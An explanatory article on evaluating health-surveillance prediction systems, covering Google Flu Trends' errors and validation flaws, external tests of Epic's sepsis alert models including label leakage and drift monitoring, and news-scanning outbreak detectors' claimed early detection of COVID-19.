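Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with 50 million of the most common US searches and made no assumptions about which ones concerned flu. For each search term they calculated its share of all searches in a region each week, Q, and related it to the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, P:

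logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + error

The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and β0 and β1 are constants estimated from the data. Testing every term in nine regions took 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of data, from 2003 to early 2007. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted each model to 96 of those weeks, correlated its estimates with the official figures for the other 32, and repeated this until they had held out every week once. They then ranked the terms by their average correlation.

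Adding together the top 45 search terms gave the best fit to the held-out weeks. All 45 concerned flu, its symptoms or complications, related illnesses, or medicines. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu. One of their topics was high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

The final model applied the same equation to the combined share of the 45 terms. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on 42 later weeks that they had not used in any earlier step and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Those weeks gave 378 data points across the nine regions, but they all came from about one year with an ordinary flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular flu remedy, could cause a false alert.

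### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic reached the United States in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. Flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's estimates captured only 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency-department visits, while Google's estimate for New York reached 1.4%.

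Google released a revised model that September, with about 160 search terms instead of about 40. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported that the correlation for the first wave rose from 0.29 under the old model to 0.95 under the new one. But Google had fitted the new model to data from that wave, so the 0.95 shows how well the model described the wave in hindsight. The larger autumn wave was a better test. The new model followed its national course closely but underestimated total excess illness by 26%.

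Then the estimates became too high. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The worst was in January 2013. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the system estimated 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness when the official figure was 4.52%.

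Google's estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official figures did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, but in 2012–13 they peaked three weeks late. An evaluation that scored only timeliness might have counted the early crossings as eight weeks of warning.

Most of this error did not show up in the correlation between the estimates and the official figures, because correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. An estimate that was double the truth every week would have a perfect correlation. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 for 2012–13, when the estimated excess illness was 2.7 times the official amount. They also found a correlation of about 0.95 between the old model and the official figures in the first pandemic wave, for which Cook and colleagues had reported 0.29. Much of the difference may come from two weeks of intense news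 coverage that Cook and colleagues left out.

### Why the estimates went wrong

Google Flu Trends was suspected of overfitting, because some of 50 million search terms will match 128 weeks of flu data by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the matches. Over 128 independent weeks, the best of 50 million series of random noise would reach a correlation of only about 0.46, and Google's terms also had to match the data in nine regions. But the actual weeks were not independent, because they came from four winters, and anything that peaks each winter will correlate with flu. The system was "part flu detector, and part winter detector", according to a critic quoted in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

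The failure in spring 2009 fits the description of a winter detector, but such a detector would not overestimate flu in nearly every week for two years, including the summers. The selected search terms were also about illness, and searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures throughout the pandemic.

There is better evidence that people changed how they searched. Terms about flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the old model's search volume. Cook and colleagues found that people searched for them less during the pandemic than expected given the level of illness. They could not establish why, but the virus may have caused different complications, or people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. The official figures may also have shifted, because people with mild symptoms seem to have been quicker to see a doctor in the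 first weeks.

Copeland and colleagues blamed the 2012–13 error on news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu. Google already had software to remove sudden spikes, since searches prompted by news usually subside within three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season. News coverage had a smaller effect in 2008, when searches for one of the system's terms increased immediately after the *New York Times* printed it.

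Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage was the main cause. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had received enormous coverage without causing similar overestimates. In the first week of 2012, a year before the surge in coverage, Google's estimate was already 65% too high. That error attracted less attention because there was little flu at the time, so it amounted to only about one percentage point.

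"The Parable of Google Flu" (2014) identifies changes to the search engine as a likely contributor. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could lead one worried person to make several flu-related searches. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of terms, so outsiders could not measure each change's effect.

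An experiment by Google shows roughly how much of the error came from an out-of-date fit. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed 39% of the error. The rest came from something new that season or from the model's design, which added all the terms together and gave them a single coefficient. A version with a separate weight for each term estimated 5.82%, though Google chose it after seeing what had gone wrong.

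### Comparison with last week's figure

Ginsberg and colleagues did not report how well a simpler method would have done. Flu levels change slowly, so last week's official figure is a good guess for this week's. From 2009 to 2015, that guess had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual figure, compared with 0.88 for Google Flu Trends. So a correlation of 0.97 in a validation study is less impressive than it sounds.

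Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) made this comparison season by season in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. They also tested a regression on the previous three weeks of official figures, the same regression with Google's estimate added, and their own model, ARGO, which combines individual search terms with official data. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by the error of repeating last week's figure, so a value above 1 means the method did worse.

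| Period | Google Flu Trends | Official data only | Official data plus Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Google Flu Trends failed this test in three of the six periods. It passed in 2009, but that may be because the revised model was trained on pandemic data. In 2011–12 its error was three times that of the simple guess. Running the test routinely would have exposed the problem a year before the press reported it.

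The test is limited as a measure of early warning because repeating last week's figure can never signal a rise before the official data do. Yang and colleagues also measured how well each method followed weekly changes. The correlation was 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and 0.44 for repeating last week's figure, so the searches contained information about turning points even though the estimated levels were badly wrong.

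Google revised the model again in 2013. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and that its peak was about 30% above the official one. Its average error was 0.211 percentage points, compared with 0.233 for a forecast based on the time of year and official data at least two weeks old. With only 30 weeks to compare, the difference was not statistically significant. A model that combined Google's estimates with the official data, and corrected for Google's recent errors, reduced the average error to 0.085.

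Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, objected that most critics had used the CDC's final figures, which health officials don't have in real time. The first published figures are based on incomplete reports. Google's mean squared error was still about 2.5 times that of the first official figures excluding the 2012–13 season, and 33 times in that season. The objection somewhat strengthens the case for the system in ordinary years, but it doesn't account for the large failure in 2012–13.

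### Testing forward in time

Randomly splitting the data into training and test weeks hides drift, because the training set then includes weeks close to the test weeks and from the same season. The cross-validation that Google used to choose its search terms had a similar weakness. No matter how the weeks were divided, at least three of the four rounds must have used some training weeks that came after weeks in the test set.

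Rolling evaluation avoids this. The evaluator fits the model to data up to a given week, estimates the next week, then moves forward a week and repeats. Google's final 42-week test did use later data, but it covered only one period, in which conditions had hardly changed. Olson and colleagues in effect extended the test. They found that the original model explained 91% of the variation in the official national figures during the fitting period, but only 64% afterwards. For New York City, the share fell from 89% to 3%. The revised model also did worse nationally after its fitting period, though it improved in New York City.

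A rolling test can still use information from the future. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) refitted its models every week but used only the final revised figures, which a forecaster would not have had. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with the unrevised figures available at the time, and ARGO's accuracy hardly changed. The CDC's FluSight challenge avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcome is known. *Flusion* (2024) describes how FluSight compared entries in 2023–24 with a baseline that extends the latest figure in a flat line.

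### Models that re-estimate themselves

Google's team planned to update its model every year. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it had done so, but Copeland and colleagues later acknowledged that the team had skipped annual updates because the 2009 version seemed to be performing well. ARGO, instead, is refitted every week to the most recent two years of data. It gives each search term its own weight and drops terms that add nothing to the official data. On average, it kept 14 of 100 terms.

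ARGO had a smaller error than the simple guess in all six periods, although Yang and colleagues designed it after Google's failures were known. It was least accurate when flu activity changed suddenly. In the first week of the 2009 pandemic, the seasonal pattern pulled its estimate too low, and it recovered a week later by giving more weight to searches. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. Weekly refitting also needs a steady supply of official figures, so it can correct drift only as fast as they arrive.

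Adding Google's estimates to official data gave mixed results. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) reduced the average error by 16% to 53% with a model that adapted over time. *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* found that adding the estimates brought no improvement in 2011–12 and raised the error from 0.30 to 0.45 percentage points in 2012–13. That study tested its models by cross-validation across three seasons, so the models probably could not reduce the weight on Google's estimates as they became less accurate during the season.

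Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates with a model that used the previous three weeks of official and search data. This reduced the mean squared error by 89% in 2012–13 and by 44% over the other seasons. In those other seasons, the corrected estimates had a smaller error than a one-week forecast from official data alone (0.215 compared with 0.301). Kandula and Shaman describe them as more accurate than the CDC's first figures too, but in their tables those figures have an error of only about 0.14. They add that their search-based estimates had no large errors in the unusually big outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

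How useful search-based estimates are to a health department depends on what it needs to forecast. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, found that these estimates improved short-term forecasts the most and added relatively little to forecasts of when a season would peak or how high the peak would be.

Researchers are still looking for search data that remain reliable without recent official figures. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) closely estimated flu levels in 2022–23 from searches alone, using about two million terms related to colds and flu. Like the 2008 test, this one covered a single later season.

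*Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) grouped 42 flu-related terms by how searches for them changed during the 2009 pandemic, then tested the groups on later flu seasons. A selected group gave more accurate and stable estimates than all the terms together. The paper found the same for COVID-19, but there it grouped the terms using data from all of 2020 to 2023, including the weeks used to test the models.

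Search data are available quickly, but the searches themselves may also lag behind symptoms. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in England with a household survey of 111,752 people in the winter of 2023–24. Changes in searches came 3 to 12 days after changes in new symptoms, depending on the symptom. Some of that lag may be an artefact, because the survey probably overestimated how long symptoms lasted and so dated their onset too early.

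## The Epic sepsis alert in hospitals

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Google's flu estimates had no effect on who caught flu, but a hospital alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, and the patient's doctors are often looking for the same illness at the same time. Both facts make it hard to tell afterwards whether the alert was right and whether it helped, and most of the disputes about the Epic model involve them.

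The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using data already in the patient's record. It is a logistic regression, which adds up the data with fixed weights and converts the total into a risk. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation only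 that year.

### The Michigan validation

The Michigan researchers took 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if the patient met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the results were these:

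| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but in only 33% of those with sepsis. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to examine 109 patients to find one case. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

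Many of the 843 patients whom the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Those 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases, though some news reports described them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. About 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed got antibiotics in time. Adding the rest to the 183 gives roughly 870 patients who were treated late or not at all. The model flagged about 21% of these patients, who most needed a warning, only slightly more than the 17% it flagged among patients who never had sepsis.

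Epic replied that the hospital's threshold was low and would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients. It said that doctors and nurses on ordinary wards should use a higher one, and that each hospital needed to tune the system first. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

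A higher threshold would have cut false alerts, but it would also have lowered sensitivity, which was already low at 33%. The AUROC would not have changed, because it covers every threshold. The 183 patients are a fair point in Epic's favour, since an early warning for even a few of them could save lives, but finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or 38 per patient.

Much of the gap in AUROC arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

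Later tests at other hospitals mostly agreed with Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once, as the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, even though a good alert would be most useful there.

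### When the doctor already suspects sepsis

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and treatment, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. It could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the data used to predict it.

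*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation, before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

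They then gave each patient the highest score that the model had produced before a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's precision was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no better than a guess.

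Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Less data is available early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore account for more than half of the decline in Epic's model.

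The scoring method may also have lowered the AUROC, even if the model was reasonably good at any given moment. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of arriving, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. Because the method used each patient's highest score, a patient who never had sepsis could have hundreds of chances to score high, while a patient treated within an hour or two could have only a handful.

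In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published benefits for patients. A retrospective study of scores can't refute that claim about outcomes. But if the model helped at those hospitals, Kamran and colleagues' results suggest it seldom did so by spotting sepsis before the doctors did. It might have prompted them to act on a suspicion they already had.

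The formal criteria are a late marker of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a widely used definition that requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis when reading vignettes than on a busy ward. Still, an alert three hours before "onset" could easily come after a doctor would have wanted to begin treatment.

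### The first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the nurses' reports with sepsis scores from four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

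| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals were cancelling elective surgery, so they had fewer healthy patients, which alone would raise the share of patients with alerts. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The rest of the rise, 410 more alerts a day, must have come from sicker patients or from the model responding differently to a new disease.

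The study did not measure accuracy, so the number of false alerts among the extra ones is unknown. COVID-19 patients were often dangerously ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. But in many hospitals, the response to an alert is designed for bacterial infections. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even a correct alert might therefore have misdirected staff when they had very little attention to spare.

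Hospitals could have caught this change with the control charts that public health and industry already use. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose that hospitals set up units to run such charts on their AI systems. A chart can follow a model's inputs, how often the outcome occurs, or the gap between predicted and actual results. In their simulation of a model that forecasts blood pressure, the link between inputs and outcome changes at the 30th patient, and the chart raises an alarm at the 35th.

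The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals allow a rough test, with the limit set at three standard deviations above the average of the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. The daily number of alerts passes that limit in the fourth week of the pandemic, after falling just short in the third. The share of patients with an alert passes it in the second week. Dividing by the number of patients detects the change two weeks earlier here because the fall in admissions at first hid the rise in alerts. A single hospital's figures would be noisier, and its chart would take longer to show the change.

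Managers could have seen from such a chart that something had changed, but not whether the model still worked. They need outcomes to judge that, and outcomes often arrive late. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a quicker substitute, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. They also favour charts that separate changes in the patients from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Either can lower overall accuracy, but only the second necessarily calls for a new model.

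### When the alert changes the outcome

Outcomes can mislead as well. Suppose a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, the staff give fluids, and the pressure holds. In the records this looks the same as a false alarm.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. If staff see the alerts and their treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 40, the records change as follows:

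| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns. If treatment had worked every time, its measured precision and sensitivity would both be zero. Feng and colleagues write that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will seem to degrade. Retraining the model on such records would make matters worse, because the new version would learn to rate patients with these signs as low-risk.

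Sepsis alerts can also produce the opposite error, in which a false alert is counted as correct. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and the patient then meets the definition of sepsis. Because both errors are possible, accuracy figures from a hospital with live alerts could be too low or too high.

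The simplest way to avoid this problem is to run the model silently, calculating scores that ward staff cannot see. Hospitals can do that before they launch an alert but are reluctant to once they depend on it. Feng and colleagues consider it statistically best to keep withholding predictions for randomly selected patients, though they say the ethics need examination. The alternative is to estimate statistically what would have happened without the alert, which requires strong assumptions to hold for as long as the monitoring continues.

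### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the locally trained version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. For each system they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

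| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Precision | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new model outperformed the original everywhere. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14%. The new model kept most of its accuracy when Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the time cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.47 for the original, so this is a clear improvement, even allowing for the different patients and methods.

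The thresholds differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while the threshold that catches 60% at Emory is 37. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but not the best precision, because sepsis is rarest there.

On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and it excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% elsewhere. If those patients are counted as missed, as a doctor would probably count them, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

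All four systems showed the alerts to staff during the study, so the alerts could have influenced the sepsis labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed from earlier years, and the old model's alerts had been running before the switch, so changing models probably made little difference to the labels. The unchanged rate doesn't rule out an effect, though, because cases that the alerts prevented and cases recorded only because of an alert might cancel out in the total.

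Two silent tests avoid it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the locally trained model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, without showing anyone the scores. They compared its output with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
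|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Although the scores and patients are the same, one definition of sepsis yields more than twice as many cases as another, and the definition with the best AUROC does not have the best precision-recall result. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases with a precision of 11%, so clinicians would have to examine 8.7 encounters for each true case found.

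The high AUROC depends partly on who is in the sample, which is another example of the spectrum effect. In 68% of encounters the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. Under Sepsis-3, removing scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but Sepsis-3 itself dates onset to a culture or an antibiotic, so there was little left to remove. A more informative test used only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although the area under the precision-recall curve rose to 0.38. This divergence suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, which makes the size of any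 leakage hard to judge.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, questioned the habit of evaluating the model only once per patient. They ran the standard version, without local training, silently on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

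The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since the nurse has to decide how to respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end. The first method takes the best score from the eight hours before the onset of sepsis. How much this inflates a model's measured performance is less certain. The other two studies found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours and 0.84 over eight when they scored individual predictions. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version without retraining it on local patients, and averaged their results across the hours of a stay. Either choice could explain some of the difference.

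Hospitals often spare their staff by silencing repeat alerts for the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert in a patient who later develops sepsis blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they found that precision stayed low. A hospital that silences alerts should therefore test the model with silencing switched on.

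### Do patients do better?

None of these three studies measured whether the alerts helped patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that theirs was not designed to, and its model ran silently, so it could not have affected care. They note that reported accuracy has generally been better for several competing systems, including COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, than for Epic's new model, but better accuracy does not establish that those systems help patients either.

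The evidence on outcomes for the original model is limited and mixed. Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems in general reliably improve outcomes.

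Comparing death rates before and after an alert's launch cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes. Hospitals may train staff in sepsis care at the same time, and a study spanning March 2020 would mostly measure the effects of COVID-19. An alert that leads doctors to diagnose milder cases would also lower the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis, even if it prevented no deaths.

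Random assignment deals with these problems. The model can score every patient, and the hospital can randomly show or hide the alert when a score crosses the threshold. Researchers then compare the two groups, including all patients whose scores crossed the threshold, whether or not they were later diagnosed with sepsis, because the alert can affect the diagnosis. The group with hidden alerts also provides a fairer measure of the model's accuracy, since no alert has changed those patients' treatment.

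Staff who see alerts for some patients may become more watchful with all of them, which would shrink the difference between patients with alerts and those without. A staggered rollout reduces that risk by switching the alert on for whole wards or hospitals, one after another in random order. During the rollout, some have the alert and others don't, so researchers can allow for changes over time that affect them all. Researchers need more patients than they would if they randomized individual patients, because people in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

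Either design needs a very large number of patients to detect an effect on deaths. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, 10.2% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Suppose an alert prevented one in ten of those deaths. Even if researchers could identify sepsis perfectly, a trial would need about 13,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 26,000 is three and a half times the number in the four systems' study. Smaller trials can measure the time to antibiotics, but faster antibiotics help only if they go to patients who need them.

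A trial's comparison group also matters because most hospitals already have some form of sepsis alert. In 2022, 65% of US hospitals had electronic alerts based on simple rules about signs of inflammation, and 47% screened patients by hand, according to the CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*. Comparing the model with no alert at all would not show most hospitals whether it improves on what they have. And because a trial tests the model, the threshold and the staff's response together, a disappointing result could mean that the alerts were wrong, that they came too late, or that nobody had time to act on them.

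## AI systems that scan news and health data for outbreaks

Systems that search the world's news for outbreaks are hard to check because nobody keeps a full list of the outbreaks that occur, especially those that no reporter covered. A hospital, by contrast, can compare each sepsis alert with the patient's record. The news-based systems also depend on what people choose to publish, much as Google Flu Trends depended on what people chose to search for. The usual evidence that they work is a list of past successes, the most famous of which is the detection of COVID-19.

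### From news report to alert

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital launched HealthMap in 2006. It collects news articles, official notices and posts from ProMED, an email service where specialists share outbreak reports. Its software identifies the disease and place in each report, tries to separate new outbreaks from background articles, and puts the results on a public map. Analysts then correct its mistakes.

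BlueDot, a company in Toronto, sells its warnings to governments and businesses. Its software scans articles in dozens of languages, and its epidemiologists check the findings before clients receive them. The company also uses airline ticket data to estimate where travellers might carry a disease.

EPIWATCH has run at the University of New South Wales since 2016. In *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe how the software searches news sites, social media and government reports at set intervals. Text-matching rules and machine-learning models extract the disease, place and outcome. Epidemiologists then review the reports and correct errors, and the software learns from their corrections.

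In all three systems, people review at least some of the warnings before users see them, which complicates any evaluation. Staff remove many false alarms, so the precision that users experience is a poor measure of the software's own precision. Staff may also discard a report of a real outbreak, and an evaluator could not detect that mistake from the alerts.

### Did they spot COVID-19 early?

The answer depends on which dates one compares:

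| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2019 | A Wuhan newspaper reports that a helicopter brought in a patient with severe unexplained pneumonia from Xiangyang, 325 km away |
| 8 December | First patient, according to the official account |
| 30 December | Wuhan has 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, and internal health notices about them leak online |
| 31 December | HealthMap and BlueDot issue alerts, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the outbreak |
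| 5 January 2020 | WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 9 January | WHO issues a statement about a new coronavirus |

HealthMap issued its alert late on 30 December in Boston, when it was already 31 December in China. Press accounts often credited BlueDot with a nine-day lead, counting from its alert to the WHO statement of 9 January. The lead shrinks to five days when measured against the first outbreak notice, and almost disappears when measured against the day WHO itself learned of the outbreak.

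Doctors in Wuhan had recognised the cluster before either system flagged it. Officials had written notices about it, and someone had leaked them. The software found those reports quickly, which is useful to a reader in Toronto who doesn't follow Chinese social media, but ProMED's human editors published a more detailed notice the same night.

The number of similar alerts that were not followed by an outbreak is harder to establish. HealthMap's software rated its Wuhan alert three out of five for seriousness, so a health agency that acted on it would also have had to act on every other alert rated three or higher. If there were 200 such alerts a year and one pandemic a decade, only one alert in 2,000 would have been about a pandemic, though others would have concerned smaller outbreaks worth knowing about. A fair test would list every such alert over several years and record what followed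 each one, but accounts of the COVID-19 alert usually don't include this list.

After the pandemic began, Kpozehouen and colleagues, who work in the programme that runs EPIWATCH, searched in Chinese for earlier reports of pneumonia or severe respiratory illness in China. They found 11 reports of pneumonia cases from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018, so a system that counted reports would have detected nothing unusual. The number of reports rose only after China had notified WHO.

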